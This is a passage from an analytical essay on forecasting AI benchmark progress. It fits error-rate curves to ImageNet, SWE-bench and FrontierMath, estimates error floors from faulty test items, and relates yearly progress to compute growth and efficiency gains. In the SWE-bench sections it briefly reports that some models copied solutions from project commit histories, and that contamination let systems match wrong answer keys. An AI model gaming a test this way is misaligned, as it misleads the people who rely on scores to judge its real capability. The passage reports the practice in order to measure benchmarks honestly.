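Two of the rival curves fit badly. The straight line gives an error of −1.9% for 2017. The power law gives 47% for 2010, when the actual error was 28.2%, and its prediction for 2018 is higher than the error the 2017 winner had already reached. Counting the power law's years from a later date would make the fit worse, and counting from an earlier one would make it more like the constant-fraction curve.

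The data are not enough to choose among the other three curves. The logistic curve fits best when the misses are measured in percentage points, but its lead nearly disappears when they are measured in logarithms. This is expected from the derivation above, because ImageNet's accuracy was already 72% in 2010, well up the S-curve. The fitted logistic's yearly fall in error therefore grows only from 28% to 35%, and the actual falls vary far more than that. A benchmark that started at 5% accuracy would distinguish the two curves much better.

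Long runs of points on one side of a fitted curve usually mean that the curve has the wrong shape. According to the blog post on Mollick's charts, one exponential overestimated all eight of the newest models, and on another chart the curve was too high at both ends and too low in the middle. The constant-fraction fit to ImageNet is too high in 2010, too low from 2011 to 2013, too high from 2014 to 2016, and too low in 2017. Random scatter would give about five runs, and this fit has four, so there is no strong reason to reject the fit.

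The log fit gives a yearly fall in the error rate of 33%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 37%. Leaving out the doubtful 2010 result changes the estimate to 35%. The interval assumes that each year's deviation from the curve is independent of the last, which is optimistic because each winner builds on earlier ones. Fitting the curve to a carried-forward series, with one value per day, would make the interval far too narrow.

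A curve with more constants can always fit at least as well, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. A common choice for short series is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = n ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

S is the sum of squared misses, n is the number of results, and k is the number of fitted constants, including one for the size of the scatter. A lower score is better, and differences below about 2 mean little. The logistic scores 0.75 lower than the zero-floor curve, which is no real difference. Adding a floor lowers the first term by 0.05 but adds 9.3 in penalties. Eight results are too few to justify estimating a floor, though ImageNet may still have one, since some of its labels are surely wrong.

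### Why the floor is so hard to find

In the equation, raising F by one point while holding E₀ and r fixed raises the error at time t by 1 − r^t points. This increase is zero at the start and grows almost in proportion to t in the first few years. A slightly smaller yearly fall would have nearly the same effect on the curve over those years. Raising the floor and making the decline faster can therefore leave the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so the two can only be separated by the later bend in the curve.

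Suppose a benchmark starts at an error rate of 30% and has a true floor of 3%, and the error above that floor shrinks by a quarter each year. An analyst who assumes a floor of zero and fits a curve through the first and fifth results will estimate that the error rate falls by 21% a year.

| Year | True floor of 3%, removable error falls 25% a year | Assumed floor of zero, error falls 21% a year |
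|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 3.4% | 0.8% |

For the first four years, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point. That is less than the 1.3 points by which chance alone moves an error rate near 20% on a test with 1,000 items. After fifteen years, however, the error rate predicted by one curve is four times that predicted by the other.

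The ImageNet data show the same trade-off. The log fit is best with a floor of about 0.2%, but other floors fit nearly as well. With the floor fixed at 1%, the best-fitting yearly fall is 37% and the typical miss rises from 14% to 15%. With a floor of 2%, the yearly fall is 42% and the typical miss is 19%. To get a 95% interval for the floor, one can try many floors, refit the other constants each time, and keep every floor whose sum of squared misses is within a set limit. For eight results and three constants, that limit is about 2.3 times the minimum sum. All floors from zero to 2% pass, and 2% is nearly as high as the lowest error anyone had achieved. After the 2014 competition, the same method could not have excluded any floor from zero to 6%.

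The record itself sets about as tight an upper limit on the floor as the fitted curve does. The choice of floor changes the prediction for 2018 modestly, from 1.4% with a floor of zero to 1.8% with a floor of 1%. Extended to 2027, the first curve predicts 0.04%, or about 37 photos in 100,000, and the second predicts 1.0%.

The estimated floor also depends on how the errors are weighted. In percentage points, the best fit to the ImageNet series puts the floor several points below zero, which is impossible, so the table above holds it at zero in that column. Choosing the floor F that makes the plot of ln(E − F) straightest gives too much weight to errors close to the floor. With F at 2%, the 2017 winner has only 0.25 points of removable error, and raising F to 2.1% cuts that by 40%, so this one result determines how straight the line looks.

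A fitted curve can also put the minimum error rate too high. One analyst, posting on an online forum, fitted logistic curves and similar S-curves based on the normal distribution to the percentage scores on four AI rankings, hoping to find some evidence of an irreducible error. All of the fits levelled off below 80% accuracy, which would mean that more than a fifth of each test was impossible to get right. He thought that share was far too high to be plausible, and preferred to conclude that improvement had slowed and that the slowdown had produced the apparent limit.

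He was right to distrust the number, but the fits do not establish the slowdown either. F stands for the floor, but a fit estimates the level at which the curve would flatten if the recent pattern continued, whatever caused that pattern. Checking the test items directly gives a better estimate of the floor, and putting that value into the equation leaves only E₀ and r to fit.

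## Estimating the lowest error the test allows

A test can mark a correct answer wrong for several reasons. The answer key may be mistaken, for instance because someone typed 1 when the house number shows a 7. An item may have two defensible answers when the key accepts only one. The people who label the data may disagree, as they do about parts of speech and about what a caller said on a bad telephone line, and the key then records only one side's answer. On tasks with no single right answer, such as repairing a computer program, the scoring software may reject work that any expert would accept.

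### From faulty items to a floor

Call an item faulty if its key or its scoring rejects at least some correct answers. Let q be the share of faulty items, e the system's true error rate, and m the chance that its answer to a faulty item matches the key anyway. Sound items make up 1 − q of the test, and the system gets a fraction e of them wrong. On the faulty items it scores only when it matches the key, so it loses a fraction 1 − m of them. Adding the two losses gives

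measured error = (1 − q)e + q(1 − m).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys and a system never gives the keyed answer on those items, so m is zero. If its true error rate is 10%, its measured error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. A later system with a true error rate of 2% has a measured error rate of 6.9%. The true error rate has fallen by 80%, but the measured rate by only 52%.

For a perfect system e is zero, so the floor is F = q(1 − m₀), where m₀ is that system's value of m. The value of m₀ depends on what is wrong with the item.

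| Fault | m₀ | Errors a perfect system makes on 100 such items |
|---|---|---|
| The key gives a wrong answer | 0 | 100 |
| Two answers are equally good and the key accepts one | 0.5 | 50 |
| People split 70 to 30, and the key records one person's view | 0.7, if the system always gives the majority answer | 30 |
| The scoring software demands a detail that the task never mentions | Close to 0 | Almost 100 |

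As long as m stays equal to m₀, subtracting the floor from the measured error leaves (1 − q)e. This is a fixed multiple of the true error, so if the true error falls by a quarter each year, the removable error does too. The curve from the previous section therefore still works on a test with faulty items, which simply determine its F. Solving for the true error gives

e = (measured error − q(1 − m)) / (1 − q).

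When m is zero, this is easier to write in terms of accuracy:

true accuracy = measured accuracy / (1 − q).

### Scores below the floor

A system that has learned the answer key's mistakes can have a lower measured error than a perfect system. In the example with 50 wrong keys, a system with a true error rate of 2% that matches 60% of the wrong keys has a measured error of 3.9%, compared with 5% for a perfect system. This happens whenever (1 − q)e is smaller than q(m − m₀).

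Contamination is one way a model can learn a test's mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. An equally good programmer who had never read the release notes would probably have failed the tests.

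A system can also learn the annotators' habits without seeing any test items. If the same people label the training and test data, and they always write "cap" where "hat" would do equally well, a system trained on their labels will too. It will then score higher than a person who knows just as much about hats but doesn't know which word the annotators prefer.

Some scoring software is too lenient instead. If it accepts wrong answers with probability a on a share u of otherwise sound items, a system with true error rate e has its measured error lowered by u × a × e. The floor does not change, because a perfect system makes no errors on these items, but weaker systems look better than they are.

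### Finding the faulty items

The most reliable way to estimate q is to draw a random sample of items, have experts answer them without seeing the key, and examine every answer that differs from the key. If 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 300 gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Checking that many items is practical for images of house numbers, but less so for mathematics problems that each take a specialist several hours.

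Having several ordinary annotators label the same items is cheaper. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently wrong with probability h. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is

d = 2h(1 − h).

If they disagree on 10% of the items, h is 5.3%, and about 5.3% of the answers in a key written by one of them would be wrong. A majority vote of three such people would be wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³, or 0.8%.

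The disagreement rate is therefore not the lowest error the test allows, although people often quote it as if it were. The calculation also fails if annotators' mistakes are not independent. When a photo is blurred or the instructions are misleading, annotators tend to make the same mistake, so it doesn't show up as disagreement. On items where opinion is divided, adding annotators will show which answer is more popular, but the minority's answer may still be reasonable.

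Many auditors save effort by first searching for items that are likely to be mislabeled. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) does this for ten widely used test sets. Its method, confident learning, flags items for which a trained model confidently predicts a different label from the one given, and people then check the flagged items. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong, averaged over the ten sets. This is a lower bound, partly because nobody checks items whose wrong label matches the model's prediction.

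ImageNet's winning error in 2017 was 2.25%, which is lower than the 3.3% average share of wrong labels. ImageNet's systems could score below that average because they had five guesses per photo, and a list of five plausible objects will sometimes include the wrong object given in the key. If ImageNet had the average share of wrong labels, an error of 2.25% would be possible with m at about a third or more.

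Other auditors review only the items that strong models fail. This finds faults efficiently but biases the estimate. The share of faulty items is much higher among the failures than in the whole test. If the auditors instead divide the number of faults by the size of the whole test, the estimate can be too low, because they are assuming that every item the models passed is sound, including any on which the models matched a wrong key. If they then correct only the keys of items that a model failed, that model's score can only rise, because the wrong keys it matched stay uncorrected.

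Reviewing a random sample of the passed items as well removes most of the bias. If the models failed N₁ items, of which a share q₁ are faulty, and passed N₂ items, of which a share q₂ are faulty, then

q = (N₁q₁ + N₂q₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, notes that reliable estimates of the best attainable score are rarely available, and uses the highest score so far instead. That is reasonable for the study's purpose of judging whether a benchmark can still separate the top models. It would not work for fitting a curve, because the latest record would always have zero removable error and every new record would lower the estimated floor.

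### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench asks a model to fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests from each project's own fix then check the model's code. The original set had many bad tasks. For the cleaned version described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In the six months to February 2026, the record on these 500 tasks rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which OpenAI considered slow. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name missing from the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked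 for things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests came from a repair of three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so its 59.4% fault rate is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so q is at least that high. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks are also faulty, q is 20%, slightly more than the record error of 19.1%.

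The value of m matters as much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, m for GPT-5.2 is 0.38. The next table applies m = 0.38 and m = 0 to the record scores, with q at 16.4%.

| Assumed m | Error due to faulty tasks | True error at the 80.9% record | Fall in removable error over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4% | 3.2% | 69% |
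| 0.38 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 40% |

The measured error fell by only 24% in those six months, so progress may have been much faster than it looked. But this assumes m did not change. If the newer models had seen more of the solutions in training, part of the fall came from a rise in m.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. The record score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews examined only those. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.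 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If q were 30% and m were zero, no system could score above 70%, yet the record was 80.3%. Dividing 80.3% by 70% gives an impossible true accuracy of 115%. The record system passed 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 sound and the engineers only 482. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents judged broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers judged broken. For this system, m was at least 0.28 by the agents' review or 0.42 by the engineers'.

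Lenient tests explain part of this. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests let incomplete work pass, but such tasks do not raise the floor. This was the main fault the engineers found in about 69 tasks and the agents found in about 30. Excluding those, each review leaves between 170 and 180 tasks that might reject correct work, which would put the highest honest score at 75–77%. The two reviews agree more closely about the floor than their totals suggest, but the record score still exceeds that limit. Contamination or copying could account for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes.

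Reviewers can also apply different standards. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The highest possible score would then be 76–85%, and the record may or may not be above it. "Unsolvable" is a stricter test than "broken" and more relevant to estimating a floor, because a vague task that a good programmer gets right half the time adds only half an item to the floor.

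### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched on 11 July 2025 with a best score of about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each turning several weeks of research into a question with a definite answer.

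The original FrontierMath Tier 4 set had 50 problems. Two were public and official scores used the other 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In May 2026, the system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which divides the work among several AI agents, solved 23, or 48%.

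Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. According to 量子位, OpenAI had found more errors than expected in its own testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find doubtful problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven for the new version of 12 June. Of the 43 that remain, 41 are private. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on them at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

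On a chart, the record jumps from 48% in May to 97.6% in September. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40%, which matches 19 faulty problems out of 48. For its index, it rescales the old scores using the formula for true accuracy and setting m to zero, so the 48% becomes 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%.

| Record | Problem set | Published score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% | 8% |
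| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Original | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 63% |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | Original | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Corrected | 88% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% | – |

Of the 50 points between May and September, about 32 come from the correction and 18 from better systems. Those 18 points are still a large improvement, because they cut the estimated true error by 88%, from 20% to 2.4%. On a test of 41 problems, that is a drop from about eight unsolved problems to one.

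The rescaling makes three assumptions:

1. No system gets credit on a faulty problem.
2. Systems would do as well on the faulty problems, once corrected, as they did on the sound ones.
3. The audit found all the faults.

The first is more plausible here than on SWE-bench. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a system is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key by luck. Epoch's change log also records correct answers that earned no credit. In January 2026 it found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as printed, but the problem statement contained an error and the answer key was for the intended version. On one private problem the grading software was at fault, and Epoch gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 after fixing it. Still, a system might earn credit on a misstated problem by guessing what its author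 meant. If two of the 23 solved problems were faulty, the true accuracy in May would be 21 out of 29 sound problems, or 72%.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48. This access might have raised m for its own models. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, although the groups are small and may contain different shares of faulty problems.

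The second assumption is harder to defend, because a complicated problem gives its author more opportunities to make a mistake. But the counts still limit what the May system could have scored on the corrected set. If all 23 solutions were to sound problems, it would have scored between 23 and 35 out of 41 (56% to 85%), depending on how many of the 12 corrected problems it could solve. Even 85% is 12 points below Astra's score, so the correction cannot account for the whole rise. Epoch has run some models on both versions, and comparing their rescaled old scores with their new ones would test the assumption directly.

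As for the third assumption, 量子位 reports that AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, with Astra solving the last one. Epoch therefore calls the tier saturated. If wrong keys are almost impossible to match by accident, 41 matched keys are good evidence that few wrong ones remain. Astra's single miss is then more likely to be its own mistake than the result of a wrong key. This evidence would be weaker if the systems and the problem writers had relied on the same unproved assumption. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

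The published series has other breaks, which rescaling does not correct. In November 2025 Epoch let models process up to ten times as much text per problem, but reran only a selection of recent models. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, and the May record came from a system with its own software around the model.

### A limit of the test or of the models

Epoch AI had come close to discovering the problem earlier. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the easier Tiers 1–3. The first run solved 29% of them. All 32 runs together solved 46%, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solutions. Across all the runs Epoch had on file, of every model, AI systems had solved 165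 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch guessed that the same models would never solve more than 70%, however many more times they were run.

Epoch AI had to decide how much of the remaining 30% was due to faulty problems. When it released FrontierMath, it had estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%, and it assumed 10% to be careful. That left 20% of the problems out of reach for the models of the time. The 2026 audit found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so 57% were sound, the same share that models had already solved.

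The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the models may have missed some sound problems and matched a few wrong answer keys. But flaws in the test probably caused much of the error that had looked like a limit on the models. The estimate of q rose from 7% to 43% only once AI systems were good enough to help experts check such problems, which takes a long time. A hard benchmark may therefore get a reliable floor only when the best systems are already close to it, which is late for forecasting.

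### Trends before and after cleaning

FrontierMath fits Liberman's claim about data quality well. If m was zero, a perfect system would have had a 40% error on the original Tier 4, while Astra's error on the corrected version is 2.4%. Epoch AI found that scores were higher across the board on the corrected version, but rankings were similar. The 2021 study of ten test sets also found that rankings stayed the same after researchers removed or corrected the wrong labels. Faulty items seem to distort comparisons between systems less than they distort estimates of how fast the error is falling.

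The last two records on the original Tier 4 show how large that second effect can be. The number of solved problems rose from 18 to 23, which reduced the measured error by 17%. If all the solved problems were sound, the number of sound problems left unsolved fell from 11 to six, or by 45%.

Forecasts change accordingly. Suppose an analyst in May 2026 had drawn curves through only the launch score and the May record, then extended them four months to September.

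| Data | Constant fraction, zero floor | Logistic curve up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 41% error | 26% error |
| Rescaled scores | 11% error | 5% error |

Astra's error in September was 2.4% on the corrected problems. Both curves predict this much better with the rescaled scores, and the logistic curve misses by about one problem out of 41. Two points per curve are far too few to choose between the shapes, and the analyst would have needed an error rate that Epoch published only in June. Still, in this example, correcting the data improved the forecast more than changing the curve did.

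SWE-bench does not provide a similar comparison. The 2024 clean-up selected 500 tasks from a larger set instead of repairing the faulty ones, so the selected tasks may have been easier as well as less flawed. By the time OpenAI measured the remaining faults, the models had already seen some of the solutions.

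## Explaining the yearly rate

If a constant-fraction curve fits a benchmark well, then r, the share of the removable error that remains after each year, has been steady. Liberman attributes this to a stream of small improvements to methods. Another explanation is that error depends in a regular way on computing power and data, which have both grown exponentially. Both explanations can produce the same curve, so a good fit is not enough to choose between them, but they lead to different forecasts if funding for AI starts to grow more slowly.

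### Many small gains

If each improvement removes 2% of the remaining removable error, then 98% of the original amount is left after one improvement, 96.04% after two, and 78.5% (0.98^12) after twelve. A field that finds twelve such improvements a year therefore cuts its removable error by 21.5% a year.

Liberman's example of an exceptional advance is a drop from 20% to 14%, which leaves 70% of the error. Ignoring the floor, the number of 2% gains with the same effect is

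n = ln 0.70 / ln 0.98 = 17.7.

About eighteen ordinary gains, or a year and a half of work at twelve a year, therefore equal one exceptional advance. Gains of different sizes add up in the same way. If the gains in one year remove shares s₁, s₂ and so on, then

−ln r = −ln(1 − s₁) − ln(1 − s₂) − …

and r stays constant as long as this sum is the same every year. Twenty-four gains of 1% give almost the same r as twelve of 2%, and so does a single gain of 21.5%. A steady rate is therefore no evidence that the gains were small.

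The explanation assumes that gains combine, so that a method that removed 2% of an older system's error still removes 2% when a team adds it to the methods adopted since. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested something close to this on small language models. They compared a modern Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, with an LSTM, the design it replaced. They also changed the Transformer's components one at a time and measured how much more compute (arithmetic operations during training) the model then needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency of 21.7 times that of the LSTM, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient.

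On a logarithmic scale, the gain was a third smaller than expected. If twelve 2% gains overlapped to the same extent, they would reduce the error only as much as eight gains that did not overlap, or by 15% a year instead of 21.5%. The error would still fall by a constant fraction each year, as long as the overlap did not grow as more methods were added.

The explanation also assumes that the number of gains found each year and their relative size stay steady. Researchers probably find the easy gains first, but more people are now looking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts growth in the sector's research and engineering staff at about 23% a year. If each person kept finding gains at the same rate, the number found each year would double about every 3.3 years, and error would fall by a larger fraction each year. For that fraction to stay constant, output per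 person would have to drop by about 19% a year, cancelling the growth in staff. That could happen, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

New models have not set records at a steady pace. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index of AI capabilities for roughly a year after March 2023, while the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This is only indirect evidence of how often improvements occur, because one new model may contain dozens of them, and more companies now release models.

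### A power law with growing inputs

Under a power law, error above the floor falls by the same proportion whenever compute grows by the same factor:

E = F + B × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and B and a are constants. With a = 0.1, for example, doubling the compute leaves 2^(−0.1), or 93.3%, of the removable error. Each doubling takes twice as much added compute as the last and removes fewer percentage points of error, so returns to compute diminish quickly.

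Now let compute grow exponentially at rate g from a starting value C₀:

C = C₀ × exp(gt)

Putting this into the first equation gives

E(t) = F + B × C₀^(−a) × exp(−agt).

Nothing in B × C₀^(−a) changes with time, so we can call it A:

E(t) = F + A × exp(−agt)

This is the constant-fraction curve, with A = E₀ − F and r = exp(−ag). Liberman's rule therefore follows even if nobody finds a better method. The same derivation works for data if C is the number of training examples.

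If compute grows G-fold a year, then g = ln G and the removable error falls by a fraction 1 − G^(−a) each year. With fivefold growth, the yearly fall is 15% for a = 0.1 and 38% for a = 0.3.

Better methods multiply the effect of compute. A method that reaches the same error with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the compute. If compute grows G-fold and efficiency improves H-fold a year, the error rate falls by a fraction 1 − (G × H)^(−a) each year. The table uses G = 5.

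| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in compute × efficiency | Yearly fall, a = 0.1 | Yearly fall, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 15% | 38% |
| 2× | 10× | 21% | 50% |
| 3× | 15× | 24% | 56% |
| 6× | 30× | 29% | 64% |

This also lets us express small gains as equivalent increases in compute. With a = 0.1, removing 2% of the removable error requires a 22% improvement in efficiency, and twelve such gains a year would make training 11 times as efficient. With a = 0.3, each gain requires only a 7% improvement, and twelve would make training 2.2 times as efficient.

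Researchers have fitted power laws to learning curves for decades. In the early 1990s, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs used a classifier's errors on small training sets to predict whether training it on a large one would be worthwhile. Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that deep learning follows power laws in several fields, and Gundlach and colleagues cite this work as one of the studies in which changing the design barely altered the exponent. In 2020, Neil Thompson, a co-author of Gundlach's paper, and other colleagues argued that progress on many benchmarks had relied heavily on growing computing power.

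For language models, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 and cite other measurements between 0.092 and 0.154. These exponents describe the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A benchmark's error rate may have a different exponent, or may not follow a power law at all.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way from compute to error rates. They give each model a capability score S and assume that accuracy on a benchmark is a logistic function of it:

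accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when accuracy rises more steeply with capability. Among models that share a training recipe, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with slope k. The odds of an error are then

E / (1 − E) = constant × C^(−αk).

When E is small, the odds are almost equal to E, so the error rate follows a power law with a zero floor and exponent a = αk. At high error rates it falls more slowly, as on the lower part of any S-curve. The average k was 0.168. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, sets the scale with α = 1, so its exponent is about 0.17. A benchmark twice as steep would have an exponent of 0.34, so 0.1 and 0.3 are both plausible values for real benchmarks.

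### How fast compute and efficiency have grown

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about fourfold for the largest training runs over the past decade, and Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1 for notable models. All three draw on work by Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm one another. The difference between these rates hardly matters when the exponent is small. With a = 0.1, fourfold growth gives a yearly fall of 13% and fivefold growth gives 15%.

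Efficiency is harder to measure. The first three rows of the next table use estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The first two were originally given as halving times of 8.4 and 9 months for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. A halving time of h months is a yearly gain of 2^(12/h). The last row is from Ho and colleagues.

| What became cheaper | Yearly gain | Range | Yearly fall in removable error, with fivefold compute growth and a = 0.1 |
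|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | 23% (20–29%) |
| Training ImageNet classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | 22% (18–31%) |
| Running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 24% (18–30%) |
| Training a model to a given capability score | 6× | 1–50× | 29% (15–42%) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study, apparently the source of the first row, so this range should not count as a fifth estimate.

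With a = 0.1, twelve 2% gains a year would require a factor of 11, which is far above all four central estimates. On a benchmark with such a low exponent, better methods alone probably could not cut the error by 21.5% a year, but better methods combined with growing compute could. With a = 0.3, the required factor is 2.2, which is below all four estimates, so small gains might be enough.

The range in the last row is wide because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives k. Ho and colleagues then attributed any rise in capability over the years beyond what k predicts from compute to better methods. The first two families imply efficiency gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies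 20-fold, because its k is lower and extra compute therefore explains less of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to drop it.

In their data, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 units of that would remain if training compute stopped growing. Better methods would then account for a little over half of the progress. The estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share due to better methods could be from a fifth to nine tenths.

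A power law is also too easy to fit when its exponent, a, is unknown. Assuming a floor of zero, the removable error on ImageNet fell by about 33% a year. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, that implies an a of 0.17, and the interval for efficiency alone allows values from 0.11 to 0.23. Nearly any yearly fall would imply some believable exponent. Testing the explanation requires training one design at several levels of compute, measuring a, and checking whether it predicts the yearly fall in the record.

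The single multiplier H is also a simplification, because a method's advantage can grow with compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77 times at 2017 budgets. When the advantage grows this way, efficiency keeps rising as budgets rise, even if researchers invent nothing new.

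Measured progress can depend on which design a model is compared with. Suppose a lab trains ever larger models of one design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its growth relative to that design is zero. An efficiency trend measured against an old design may therefore be a poor guide to how much current models are improving.

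### Small gains or a few jumps

To check how much of a decline came from its largest step, we can use

share = ln(error before the step / error after it) / ln(first error / last error).

The logarithms make the shares add up to 100%. Anyone with a good estimate of the floor should subtract it from all four errors first. The shares below use the results from earlier sections and assume a floor of zero.

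| Record series | Steps | Largest step | Its share | Share if all steps were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3 | 5.15% to 2.16% | 55% | 33% |
| ImageNet challenge | 7 | 6.66% to 3.57% | 25% | 14% |
| ARC-AGI-3, shortfall | 3 | 69.8% to 37.3% | 64% | 33% |

The largest step is nearly twice the average in each case, so progress was uneven, but no single advance accounts for all the progress in any series. Missing records would make progress look more uneven than it was. If an unrecorded system had reached 3.3% on the house numbers between the results of 5.15% and 2.16%, the largest step's share would drop from 55% to 38%. A yearly competition has a similar problem, because the winning entry combines everything its team borrowed or invented since the last round.

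Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who makes the record jumps by tracing links between the researchers and institutions behind about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code. Communities were more likely to improve the record if they spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies, and kept working on a benchmark. An improved record then became a turning point for many members of the community. The persistence fits Liberman's account of groups that test themselves constantly. The turning points suggest that some results redirect other researchers' work, which a model of equal and independent 2% gains leaves out.

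The best evidence on the methods themselves comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to attribute the efficiency gains in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 to individual changes. Most of the changes they tested one at a time improved efficiency less than twofold. They then extrapolated their measurements to 2023 training budgets and added a few estimates from the literature, which gave a total gain of 3,360 times.

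| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
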